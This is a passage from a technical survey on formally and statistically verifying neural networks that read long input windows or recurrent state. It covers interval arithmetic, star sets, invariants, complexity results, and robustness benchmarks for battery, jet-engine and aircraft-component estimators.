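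The experiment used 1,000 calibration episodes and 500 test episodes, with α = 0.1. Each episode's score was the error at a randomly chosen time for a guarantee at one random moment, or the largest error in the episode for a guarantee covering the whole episode. Hoxha and colleagues repeated the experiment with Waymo driving data, using 1,066 calibration and 567 test recordings of 8.8 seconds each. The clearance was sufficient essentially all the time, and the table shows how often the monitors could certify this.

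| Data | Prediction | Certified, guarantee for one random moment | Certified, guarantee for the whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | whole period | 87.4% | 36.5% |
| Crossing | step by step | 60.0% | 36.2% |
| Waymo | whole period | 85.5% | 40.7% |
| Waymo | step by step | 74.4% | 65.5% |

The stronger guarantee requires a larger safety margin because one bad moment determines an episode's score. For the whole-period prediction at the crossing, the margin that the monitor subtracts from its estimate rose from 0.56 to 5.61.

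### Options for 50 or 200 delayed inputs

If a realistic simulator is fast enough, random testing is the best choice for either number of inputs. It is also the only one of these methods that could plausibly reach a limit like 10⁻⁹. As in Zakrzewski's test, the simulated histories must be representative and independent.

Without a simulator, conformal prediction can work for windows of either length, but only for much looser limits. With 1,000 separate flights, the smallest possible α is about 1 in 1,000. The flights must also be exchangeable with future ones, which would not be true if the aircraft later flew different routes or its sensors aged. With one long recording, the designer must instead assume that the signal is stationary and that its dependence fades at a known rate, assumptions that the recording can support but not prove.

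The semidefinite program is practical to solve for a small network with 200 inputs, and it assumes only that the mean and covariance are correct. But its bounds are so wide that it would suit only a network whose output stays far from its limits.

Probabilistic hulls might work for 50 inputs if the histories vary mainly in a few directions. For example, if a signal is a random walk from a known starting value, three directions account for 93% of the variance in a window of 50 readings. The boxes can align with these directions, and the algorithm could make most of its cuts along them. CROWN would still have to bound the network's response to the remaining variation, and the designer would have to assume that the histories are Gaussian.

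For networks in a control loop, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a classifier to recognise histories that the controlled system can produce, then estimating the failure probability from random samples of those histories. The estimate depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the classifier may exclude a rare but possible history.

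## Models that feed their outputs back: bounding sets of histories

A model that predicts a machine's next output can also predict the one after that by adding its first prediction to the input window for the next step. Random simulations can estimate how often this loop reaches an unsafe state. A deterministic proof has to cover every possible history, so the verifier calculates with sets of histories instead of single ones.

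Xiang and colleagues did this for neural NARMA models, which read recent states and recent control inputs. The verifier specifies a range for every state in the starting window and for the control inputs at every step. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Enclose the possible windows in a box and cut the range of each input i into M_i equal segments, which divides the box into cells.
2. Bound the network's output over each cell with interval arithmetic.
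3. Take the union of these bounds as the set of possible next states.
4. Put this set into the window as the newest past state and drop the oldest.

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it uses the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. The lowest value comes from the opposite ends. If the activation function never decreases, as with ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, applying it to these two values gives the ends of the neuron's output range. The output ranges are the inputs to the next layer.

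The two-neuron network from the fuel gauge example shows how this compares with a grid of test points:

f(x) = 2 tanh(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 3 tanh(0.3x₁ − 0.4x₂)

In the cell where both inputs lie between 0.95 and 1, the first sum ranges from 1.33 to 1.40 and the second from −0.115 to −0.08. The output therefore lies between 1.978 and 2.114, a range 0.136 wide. Testing the centre of the same cell with K = 3.5 gives a wider range, 0.247, because K allows for the steepest slope everywhere and the first neuron is levelling off here. Over all 400 cells, interval arithmetic proves without a Lipschitz constant that the output lies between −0.045 and 2.501, slightly tighter than the bounds of −0.046 and 2.541 from the centre tests.

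If the union of the bounds never touches the unsafe region, the model is safe for the steps calculated. Otherwise the algorithm returns "uncertain".

### Two inputs, and then twelve

Xiang and colleagues tried the algorithm on two NARMA models. The first had five hidden neurons, one state that started between −0.2 and 0.2, and a control input between 0.8 and 1.2. Using 100 cells per step, they proved that the state would not exceed 16 within 50 steps.

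The second model predicted the height of a magnet floating above an electromagnet. Its network had eight hidden neurons and took the previous height and coil current as inputs. The height started between 4 and 5 millimetres, and the current could vary between 0.1 and 1.1 amperes. The calculation took 0.05 seconds with 25 cells per step and 0.47 seconds with 400, which gave tighter bounds. After 40 to 50 steps, the lower bound on the height was steady at about 0.7 with 400 cells but still falling towards 0.6 with 25. All 200 simulated trajectories stayed inside both sets of bounds. Xiang and colleagues did not check a safety requirement for the magnet.

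Both models had only two inputs, one past state and one control input, so neither experiment tested a long window. A model of the magnet probably needs one, because the magnet's equation of motion also depends on its speed, which can't be determined from a single past height.

The number of cells per step is the product M₁ × M₂ × … × M_n, so it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of test points. The magnet calculation took about 24 microseconds per cell per step. At that speed, a model with two outputs, one control input and three delays on each, which has 12 inputs, would take about 3,100 years per step with 20 segments per axis. Using five segments per axis would cut this to 1.6 hours per step, or a little over three days for 50 steps, but the bounds would be much wider. A deeper network would need smaller cells because the overestimate grows from layer to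 layer.

### Lost dependence between delayed copies

Step 4 causes a second problem, which would remain even if the computer were fast enough to handle all the cells. The algorithm stores a separate range for each entry in the window and allows every combination of values from those ranges. But the newest state was calculated from the older ones, so many of these combinations are impossible.

A model with two past values and no control input is enough to show the effect:

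x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5x(k−1)

Suppose x(k) and x(k−1) both lie between 0 and 1. Then x(k+1) lies between −0.5 and 1. For the next step, the model subtracts 0.5x(k) from x(k+1). If the verifier treats the two as independent, the lowest result is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1. Substituting the formula for x(k+1) gives a different answer:

x(k+2) = x(k) − 0.5x(k−1) − 0.5x(k) = 0.5x(k) − 0.5x(k−1)

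This lies between −0.5 and 0.5, an interval half as wide as the range the verifier computed. The error compounds because each overly wide range goes into the window for later steps.

| Steps ahead | True range | Range with independent values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 |
| 6 | −0.125 to 0.125 | −3.5 to 3.5 |
| 10 | −0.031 to 0.031 | −12.2 to 12.2 |

The real system settles to zero, but the calculated range eventually grows by about 37% per step. A verifier using only the right-hand column could not rule out instability.

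Smaller cells do not fix this. After the first step, the box of possible windows includes x(k) = 1 with x(k+1) = −0.5, which is impossible because x(k+1) is at least 0.5 when x(k) = 1. However finely the verifier divides the box, one of the cells will contain this impossible window. The two models that Xiang and colleagues tested avoid the problem only because they take a single past state and a control input that can have any value in its range at every step.

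Interval arithmetic has a well-known weakness: it treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable. *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) illustrates this with x − x, which is always zero. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. The same kind of overestimate occurs inside a network whenever several neurons read the same input, but there smaller cells do reduce the error.

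One way to keep the dependence is to follow each starting cell through all the steps without merging the results. In the example, there are 10,000 starting cells, and a cell 0.01 wide produces a range 0.24 wide after ten steps. But each additional past value in the window would multiply the number of cells by 100, and a control input would add a new uncertain value at every step.

Lützow and Althoff (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of ARMAX Models*, found a much cheaper solution for linear models. ARMAX models predict the next output as a weighted sum of past outputs, inputs and disturbances. Their first method gives each uncertain quantity a label and carries the labels through the calculation. In the example, it would write the starting values as

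x(k) = 0.5 + 0.5λ₁ and x(k−1) = 0.5 + 0.5λ₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1. Then x(k+1) = 0.25 + 0.5λ₁ − 0.25λ₂. When the software subtracts 0.5x(k), it combines the two terms in λ₁ before working out any range, which leaves x(k+2) = 0.25λ₁ − 0.25λ₂. That gives the correct range of −0.5 to 0.5.

The second method rewrites the model so that each future output depends directly on the starting window and the later inputs. Because each uncertain quantity then appears only once, ordinary sets without labels are exact. A third method reuses earlier results, so its running time grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically.

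For a model of a walking pedestrian, Lützow and Althoff also ran the calculation without tracking dependence. The first predicted set was identical to the exact one, but they report that later sets "blow up". The exact methods can handle very long windows because a linear model turns one labelled sum into another, so nothing has to be cut into cells. With two outputs and 600 past time steps (1,200 past outputs), the fastest method calculated the sets for 2,400 further steps in 29 seconds.

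A neural network applies nonlinear functions to these sums, and the verifier has to account for the nonlinearity. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) extends the approach to nonlinear NARX models by replacing the model with a linear approximation along a reference trajectory and adding a set that encloses the error. This should work well when the possible histories stay close to the reference, because the error set grows as they spread.

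### Storing a state instead of a window

A designer can avoid long windows altogether by using a recurrent network, which reads only the newest input and updates its stored state:

h(t) = γ(W_h h(t−1) + W_x x(t) + b)

The state h may contain only a few numbers, and for a single update the verifier needs to consider only these and the newest input. Determining which states can occur is hard because they depend on all the earlier inputs.

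The most direct approach is unrolling, in which the verifier makes T copies of the network, one for each time step, and connects the state output of each copy to the next. The result is an ordinary feedforward network, so existing methods apply. But every copy has its own inputs, so a network with m inputs per step becomes one with mT inputs and T times as many neurons. Unrolling therefore brings back the input window that the designer had avoided. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), which verifies agents with memory against requirements that can extend over unlimited time, notes that the unrolled network "blows up" as the number of steps increases.

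In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues give an example of how quickly a network grows when it is unrolled. Their network has a state of only seven numbers and imitates an experiment in which people watch moving dots and report whether they drift left or right. A run lasts 110 steps, including 50 in which the network receives a noisy signal. The unrolled network has 770 hidden neurons and 50 uncertain readings.

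### Following the set of states

The alternative to unrolling is to calculate the set of possible states after each step and use it as the starting point for the next. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) do this for ReLU networks in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*. They use star sets, which are flat-sided regions described by linear inequalities on auxiliary variables. New inputs add new variables and the old ones remain, so the set records how the state depends on earlier inputs.

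When a ReLU's weighted sum can be either positive or negative within a set, the exact method splits the set in two, one part for each case. With s numbers in the state and r outputs, there can be up to 2^(Ts+r) sets after T steps.

The actual number of sets varies widely from case to case. Tran and colleagues tested a small network at 25 inputs. They held each input constant over time, except that every number in it could vary by up to 0.01 at every step. After 20 steps, 12 of the 25 cases still had only one or two sets, and the check took a few hundredths of a second. In the worst case there were 3 sets after 5 steps, 34 after 10, 377 after 15 and 4,181 after 20, and the time rose from 0.05 seconds to more than six minutes. If the number kept growing elevenfold every five steps, there would be nearly eight billion sets after 50 steps. Even so, the exact method was on average about ten times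 as fast as a tool based on unrolling.

The approximate method keeps a single set. If a neuron's weighted sum z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the software replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with the triangle

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This contains every true output y along with some impossible ones. Calculating l and u exactly requires linear programs, so the user can save time by accepting rougher estimates for some or all neurons.

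### Finding limits that hold forever

Following the states can only prove something about a fixed number of steps, but an invariant can cover any number. An invariant is a set of states that contains the starting state and is closed under the network's updates, meaning that every permitted input takes the network from any state in the set to a state in the set. If the set contains no unsafe state, the network is safe for as long as it runs.

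Take a network with one neuron,

h(t) = ReLU(0.5h(t−1) + x(t)),

where every input lies between 0 and 1 and the state starts at 0. The set 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 is an invariant, because the largest possible next state is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. One line of arithmetic replaces an unrolled network with one input for every step.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. Zhang and colleagues start with a set of possible states, calculate where the network can take it in one step, and enlarge the set to include the result. They repeat this until the set stops growing or reaches an unsafe state. In the one-neuron example, the upper limit would go from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it. The software can force the process to end by enlarging the set more than the step requires, for example to 0 ≤ h ≤ 3. This is also an invariant, but it is too loose to prove a requirement of h ≤ 2.1. *Probabilistic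 Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* states that, in general, precise invariants for nonlinear networks are difficult to compute and the results are often too loose.

For the dot-watching network, Zhang and colleagues checked whether it always chose the right direction if every reading in the signal lay within a given range. They tried 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes for each. They solved 27 with invariants and 23 using the same software without them. An earlier star-set tool solved 19 with its exact method and 25 with its approximate one. The star-set tool took half a second for each of the three cases left unsolved with invariants. Zhang and colleagues described their sets by corners and faces, and in these cases the number of faces reached about 100,000 within 15 steps.

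*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses invariants that bound each stored value as a function of time. These allow the recurrent network to be replaced with a feedforward one of the same size, however many steps the proof covers. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz reported that their method was orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools.

Tran and colleagues compared their approximate method with this one on six speaker-recognition networks. Each network takes 40 numbers as input per step, so a 20-step test has 800 uncertain inputs. The table shows how many of the 25 cases each method proved at 20 steps and the average time per case. The first column gives the number of memory units in each of the two recurrent layers.

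| Memory units | Invariants | Star sets, exact ranges | Star sets, rough ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 0 | 25 in 5.0 s | 23 in 0.08 s | 23 in 0.05 s |
| 2 + 2 | 25 in 8.3 s | 9 in 92 s | 6 in 0.28 s |
| 4 + 0 | 12 in 151 s | 25 in 0.13 s | 24 in 0.05 s |
| 4 + 2 | 15 in 14 s | 18 in 14 s | 15 in 0.33 s |
| 4 + 4 | 8 in 2.6 s | 21 in 509 s | 12 in 0.43 s |
| 8 + 0 | 2 in 14 s | 17 in 11 s | 9 in 0.07 s |

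The invariant tool's perfect scores are doubtful. On the small network used for the exact tests, it reported all 25 cases as robust, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. The tool still reported all 25 as robust when they raised the permitted disturbance from 0.01 to 1. A loose invariant can make a verifier fail to prove a true property, but it should never lead to a proof of a false one. Either the software contains an error or the two tools were not checking the same thing. This discrepancy matters for certification because the verification tool is part of the evidence.

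These proofs also cover only small disturbances around one constant input for 20 steps, or two seconds at ten readings a second.

More recent work studies networks in closed loops. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, connect a recurrent model of a machine to a recurrent controller, so that each output becomes the next input and the run depends only on the starting state. Their method stores pairs, each consisting of a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. This preserves the dependence between the two states, which would be lost if each had a separate range. The verifier can also work backwards, selecting the pairs that end in an unsafe region to obtain exactly the starting states that lead there.

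For each undecided ReLU, Zhang and Xu add a variable that can only be −1 or 1, instead of splitting the set. If N neurons are undecided over the whole run, one description with N of these variables can represent up to 2^N pieces. The description grows in proportion to N, but checking it against an unsafe region can still take exponential time. The user can therefore limit the number of these variables. The software uses them for the neurons where the triangle would add the most area and uses triangles for the rest. In a demonstration with ten hidden neurons, raising the limit steadily shrank the calculated set at step 5.

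### Why a narrow network is not enough

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that keeping the recurrent network very small does not, in general, make verification easy. They consider a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons in each layer, which repeatedly receives its own output and no other input. The verifier must decide whether any point in a given starting box leads to a point in a given target box.

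The difficulty depends on how the problem limits the number of steps T:

- If the size of the problem grows in proportion to T, the question is NP-complete, which puts it among the problems for which all known general methods can take exponential time.
- If T is written as an ordinary number, so that a million steps takes only a few digits, the question is NEXP-complete. No method can solve every such problem in polynomial time, and this does not depend on any unproved conjecture.
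- If there is no limit on T, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every network.

The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, and another stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. A third number is working space. The proof encodes each part of the tape as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one, so 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. Fractions whose first digit is 1 are at most 0.5, and those whose first digit is 3 are at least 0.75. This gap lets a continuous function, such as a ReLU network, read the first digit.

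Earlier constructions of this kind, in which the starting state holds the input, worked only for correctly encoded starting points. Almost no point in a box is a valid encoding, so a verifier could find a path to the target that didn't correspond to any computation of the machine. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth number as a flag that becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit and can never return to zero. The target requires this flag to be zero, so only genuine computations count.

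This complements the earlier finding that verification gets harder with the number of inputs. A network with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs can be verified in polynomial time by listing its linear regions. Here the number of inputs is fixed at four, and the difficulty comes from the number of steps. A short window or a small state removes one source of exponential growth, but running the network in a loop adds another. Verifying even a single pass is NP-complete with four inputs if the network can have any number of layers.

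The third result does not strictly apply to a real controller, which stores numbers with limited precision. A 64-bit number holds about 26 of the base-4 digits, so the imitation fails on a longer tape. Four such numbers have at most 2²⁵⁶ possible states, which a program could follow in principle but not in practice. Some of the difficulty remains without perfect precision. For networks with up to six neurons per layer and smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, the problem is still NP-complete when the verifier only has to distinguish outputs within δ of the target from those more than 2δ away.

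These results concern the hardest networks, and a trained controller is unlikely to simulate a Turing machine. Bournez and colleagues see restrictions on the network's weights or dynamics as the remaining way to make verification tractable. The one-neuron network with the invariant 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 has such a restriction. It halves its stored value at every step, so the effect of old inputs fades. Stability certificates for control loops can be used to look for similar behaviour in larger systems.

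## Windows of sensor data: proofs around recorded histories

Many networks that read long windows estimate a quantity, such as the charge left in a battery, and compute the next estimate from new sensor readings rather than from their own earlier outputs. Verifiers can often prove something useful about such networks, even with hundreds of inputs, if the proof covers only windows close to a recorded one. They prove that the output stays within limits for every window in that neighborhood, rather than for the whole admissible box.

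This property, local robustness, does not reduce the number of inputs, so a grid of test points would still be far too large. A verifier can use the network's weights instead. In a small box around the recorded window, most ReLU neurons are always on or always off, so the network is almost linear there. Bounding a linear function of 500 inputs takes little more work than bounding a function of five. The worst case is still hard, because a small box can contain as many changes of neuron state as a large one.

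### Carrying a set through the network

Pal and colleagues describe the small box as a star set, like those that Tran and colleagues used for recurrent networks. A star has a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to v_m, and linear constraints on m variables:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Cα ≤ d.

The recorded window is the centre of the star set, and each uncertain reading adds a basis vector with its own variable. For example, if a window covers four sensors over four time steps and only one reading is uncertain, by up to 2 units, the centre has 16 entries but the star set has only one variable, with −2 ≤ α₁ ≤ 2. The number of variables therefore depends on the number of uncertain readings, not on the length of the window.

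A fully connected layer first computes Wx + b. This maps the star exactly to another star with centre Wc + b, basis vectors Wv₁ to Wv_m, and the same constraints. Convolutional layers apply the same few weights at successive positions along the window. They are also linear at this stage, so they transform a star in the same way.

Activation functions are harder. A small network from Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, shows why:

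f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

Suppose x and y are two readings between 0 and 1. The output is the larger of the two, so it never exceeds 1. The box of possible readings is a star with x = 0.5 + 0.5α₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5α₂, where α₁ and α₂ lie between −1 and 1. The first ReLU changes nothing because x is never negative. The second receives y − x, which can be positive or negative.

The exact method splits the star in two along y = x. Where y is larger, the second neuron outputs y − x, so the network outputs y. In the other part, the neuron outputs 0 and the network outputs x. The network's maximum output is 1 in both parts, which is correct.

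The approximate method keeps one star and adds a variable α₃ for the neuron's output. It confines α₃ to the same triangle as before, which here means

α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ y − x, α₃ ≤ (y − x + 1)/2.

The output x + α₃ can then be as high as (x + y + 1)/2, or 1.5 when both readings are 1. This limit is valid but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1. However, each undecided neuron adds only one variable instead of splitting the star. Pal and colleagues used this approximate method.

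### A battery and a jet engine

The battery network estimates the remaining charge from voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current over 30 time steps, which makes 150 inputs. The training data came from a driving cycle at 25°C and the test data from one at −10°C. The engine network estimates how many more cycles a jet engine can run. Its 510 inputs are two operating settings and 15 sensor readings at each of 30 time steps, taken from a simulation of engines wearing out.

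Pal and colleagues disturbed either one input signal or all of them, at only the last time step or at all 30. They set the size of the disturbance as a percentage of the mean. For 100 consecutive windows, they checked whether the output bounds stayed within 5% of the true charge, or within 10 cycles of the engine's true remaining life. Because these limits are set around the true value, the test covers accuracy as well as robustness.

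| Network | Disturbed readings | Uncertain inputs | Windows proved out of 100, from smallest to largest disturbance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | one signal, last step | 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.7 s |
| Battery | one signal, all steps | 30 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 21 s |
| Battery | all signals, last step | 5 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 to 1.1 s |
| Battery | all signals, all steps | 150 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 36 to 164 s |
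| Engine | one signal, last step | 1 | 13, 13, 13 | 1.1 to 1.3 s |
| Engine | one signal, all steps | 30 | 13, 12, 8 | 33 to 108 s |
| Engine | all signals, last step | 17 | 13, 13, 13 | 10 to 11 s |

The disturbances for the battery were 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%. Every window passed when all five signals were uncertain by 1%, but none passed at 2.5%. Loose bounds may have caused these failures.

A second measure is the share of the computed output range that overlaps the permitted range. For the battery with all signals disturbed, this overlap averaged 74% at a disturbance of 2.5%, 36% at 5% and 18% at 10%. If the permitted range lies entirely inside the computed one, an overlap of 74% means the computed range is about 35% wider than permitted. The overlap can help a designer see how close a proof came to succeeding, but it is not a probability of safe operation. A certificate would have to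 be based on the windows that passed completely.

Disturbing all 30 time steps gave the same battery scores as disturbing only the last one. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last step influences the output most, but the network's design may provide a simpler explanation. The diagram in Pal's dissertation, *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which includes this study, shows that the battery network has fully connected layers and no convolutional ones. In the study's formula, a fully connected layer processes each time step separately. The final estimate therefore seems to depend only on the five readings from the last step, two of which are already averages. If so, the other 145 inputs have no effect on it, and the battery results are of little use for judging verification over long windows.

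The extra inputs still make verification slower. Verification took 30 times as long with one signal disturbed at all steps as with it disturbed at the last step, although the figure in the study's text is "almost three times". Larger disturbances also took longer to verify when all signals were uncertain, probably because they left more neurons undecided.

The engine network combines readings from different times through five convolutional layers. Even when only a single reading was disturbed, just 13 of its 100 windows were proved. The main cause is probably inaccuracy. The network's root-mean-square error was 17 cycles and the tolerance was only 10, so many estimates would be outside the limits without any disturbance. Disturbing one sensor at all 30 steps reduced the number of proved windows from 13 to 8, so the older readings matter for this network. The size of these disturbances is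 unclear, because the results table lists 1%, 2.5% and 5% while the text gives 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%.

Pal and colleagues left out the engine test with all 510 inputs uncertain because it took too long. They also consider it unlikely that noise would affect every sensor for such a long time. But real sensors normally have small errors in every reading, and the omitted test would have covered that case.

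They also wanted to show that the engine's predicted life only decreases, so they fitted a straight line to the predictions and treated its downward slope as a guarantee. This does not prove the property, because a fitted line can slope downwards even if some predictions rise.

Pal's dissertation includes a clearer example of the effect of disturbing a whole history. A recurrent network classified half-second sounds as white, brown or pink noise, using two features of the sound at each time step. When one feature was disturbed by 70% of its mean at a single step, the method proved that the classification would not change for 94% of 300 sounds. When the feature was disturbed at every step, the proportion fell to 26%. With a disturbance of 90% of the mean, the proportions were 63% for a single step and 8% for every step.

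### Splitting what the bounds cannot settle

When approximate bounds are too loose, a program can often complete the proof with branch and bound. It first bounds the output over the whole set of inputs. If the bounds satisfy the requirement, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program tests some individual inputs, since a single violation would disprove the requirement. If it finds none, it splits the set and repeats the process for each part. Smaller parts have tighter bounds, so more of them need no further splitting.

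Input splitting halves the range of one input at a time. For the network that returns the larger of two readings, it gets close to the correct upper limit of 1 but never reaches it. However often the program halves the two ranges, one part contains the corner x = y = 1 and points on both sides of the line x = y, so the second neuron stays undecided there. If that part is a square with side s, the upper limit on the output is 1 + s/2. After ten halvings of each input, the proven limit is 1.0005.

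Neuron splitting creates one part where the neuron is on and another where it is off. In the example, these are y ≥ x and y ≤ x. The network is linear on each part, so a single split proves the limit of 1.

Input splitting works well for a few inputs. Halving every input once gives 32 parts for five inputs but 1.4×10⁴⁵ for 150. With neuron splitting, the number of parts depends on how many neurons are undecided. A small disturbance may leave only a few undecided even in a network with hundreds of inputs, but a large one can leave hundreds undecided, which makes neuron splitting impractical too. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

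Neuron splitting requires the program to carry the condition on each neuron through its later calculations, which takes more elaborate optimization. Hjort and Rezine obtain a similar effect by cutting the input space at an angle. Their program calculates a lower and an upper limit on an undecided neuron's weighted sum, both of them linear functions of the network's inputs. It then makes up to three parts:

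- In the first part, the lower limit is at least zero, so the neuron is on.
- In the second, the upper limit is at most zero, so the neuron is off.
- In the third, zero lies between the two limits, so the neuron may still be undecided.

To bound the output over one of these parts, the program rotates the coordinate axes so that one is perpendicular to the cut. In the example, that axis measures y − x. The condition on the neuron then becomes a limit on one coordinate, which existing bounding methods can use. A linear program finds the ranges of the new coordinates. It involves only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so its size does not depend on the number of neurons.

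Hjort and Rezine compared this method with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. ReluVal halves one input at a time. Their method needed fewer parts in 94% of the tests. In one test, it finished with 64 proved parts, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But it was faster in only 12% of the tests, because solving the linear programs takes time.

They expect the method to help most when a property depends on strong correlations between inputs. Angled cuts might therefore suit long windows from slow sensors. But the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so these tests do not show how the method would perform with 150.

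### An aircraft maintenance benchmark

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a problem from the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace that the annual competition has included since at least that year. In it, three convolutional networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a window of sensor readings. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Airlines could use such estimates to plan maintenance, and pilots could see them in flight.

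The benchmark has 62 test cases of three kinds. Robustness cases let 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% around a recorded window. Monotonicity cases shift the inputs by 5% to 20% and check that the estimate moves in the right direction. If-then cases require the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

In 2026, seven programs solved all 62 cases, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in the other 17. SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling and optimization, also found all 17 counterexamples, so the violations were fairly easy to find. It reported only one property as true, and its method cannot guarantee that answer. The 45 proofs required methods that bound the whole set.

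The proofs were quick as well. For the last four proofs in Ladner and colleagues' published list of run times, PyRAT took 0.6 to 1.3 seconds, and NNV, the star-set program that Pal and colleagues had extended, took 9 to 12 seconds. The rules allowed an average of nearly six minutes per case.

These networks are much larger than the fuel gauge network and have far more inputs than a grid could handle. But in the robustness cases, at least 384 of the 400 inputs keep their recorded values. A proof for 16 uncertain readings is useful if a few sensors are unreliable or a few samples are corrupted. It does not cover small errors in all 400 readings at once.

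Another benchmark in the same competition uses networks with just two to six inputs, but its property is global, meaning that it has to hold for every state in a bounded region. NNV solved all 62 Collins Aerospace cases but only 5 of these 12, although it had less time per case. The best three programs solved all 12. A program's success with 800 inputs is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a global property, even one with six inputs.

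As with the recurrent networks, the verification programs can be wrong. In the competition's main group of benchmarks, the organizers counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum, including cases with missing counterexamples. Both were among the seven programs that solved every Collins case, and neither made an error there. The agreement between several programs is good evidence that those 45 proofs are correct, though some of the programs use similar methods.

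Checking a reported violation is easier because the organizers can run the network on the counterexample, though the result can still depend on rounding. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the program received full points, but the organizers did not use the counterexample to reject another program's proof. They would eventually like programs to supply proofs that others can check.

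### From recorded windows to normal operation

The boxes around recorded windows cover almost none of the admissible set. If each reading can vary by 1% of its range in either direction, a box spans 2% of each axis, and covering the set for n readings takes at least 50ⁿ boxes. For the five readings that seem to determine the battery network's final estimate, that is 313 million boxes. At 0.77 seconds each, the proofs would take about 7.6 years on one computer, or a few days on a thousand. The engine network has 510 inputs and would need about 10⁸⁶⁶ boxes.

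Although most of those boxes contain histories that no engine could produce, future windows are less likely to fall inside the boxes already proved as the window gets longer, because every reading has to match. If an engine repeated a recorded history exactly, sensor errors were independent, and each new reading had a 99% chance of being within the permitted disturbance, all the readings in a 150-reading window would be within it 22% of the time. For a window of 510 readings, this would happen 0.6% of the time.

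Consecutive windows can overlap, so 100 of them are not 100 separate pieces of evidence. If each 30-step window starts one step after the previous one, 100 windows cover only 129 time steps in total. The percentage of proved windows summarizes one short stretch of one recording, although Pal and colleagues describe it as a measure of global robustness.

Local proofs become more informative when the verifier combines them with random sampling. The verifier draws independent windows from representative operation and tries to prove local robustness for each. The formula for random tests with no failures then applies, with a failed proof counting as a failure. If 13,800 windows all pass, the verifier can conclude, with δ = 10⁻⁶, that the proof would fail for less than 0.1% of the windows in operation. This takes about four hours at one second per proof, and nearly six days at the 36 seconds that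 the battery network needed with all its inputs uncertain.

This is a stronger result than evaluating the network once on each of the 13,800 windows, because each proof covers every disturbance up to the permitted size, including combinations of sensor errors that a random test would almost never produce. The statistical part of the guarantee concerns only which histories occur, and it depends on the sample being representative. Checking accuracy as well as robustness requires the true charge or remaining life for every sampled window.

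The approach cannot reach the strictest aviation limits, because checking the required 20.7 billion samples would take about 650 years at one second per proof. A single failed proof would also end the test, even if the network was safe and the proof failed because of a loose bound.

Between the proved boxes, the verifier can prove only what follows from a Lipschitz constant K. If the property holds with slack η throughout a box, it also holds within a distance of η/K outside the box. This covers very little when there are hundreds of inputs. If 510 readings each differ by 0.01 from the nearest point of the box, the Euclidean distance is 0.23.

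The gaps would not matter if a program could verify each window as it arrived. The true charge or remaining life would not yet be known, so the program could check only that small sensor errors would not change the estimate much. A proof that takes a second would be fast enough for an engine's remaining life, which changes over many flights. The battery proofs that covered all 150 inputs took 36 to 164 seconds, which is too slow for a battery monitor that produces a new estimate every second.

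## Delays inside a control loop: certificates and smaller grids

A controller's output changes the readings it later receives, whereas a battery monitor's estimate does not change the battery. If those readings arrive late, the controller responds to an earlier state of the system and may correct too strongly or for too long. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2016), in *Validated Simulation-Based Verification of Delayed Differential Dynamics*, warn that a delay can destabilise an otherwise stable loop, so a proof that ignores the delay may be wrong for the real system.

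### When the state is a stretch of the past

The state of a system is the information needed to predict its future. For x′(t) = −x(t), where x′ is the rate of change of x, one number is enough. A delay of τ seconds changes this:

x′(t) = −x(t − τ)

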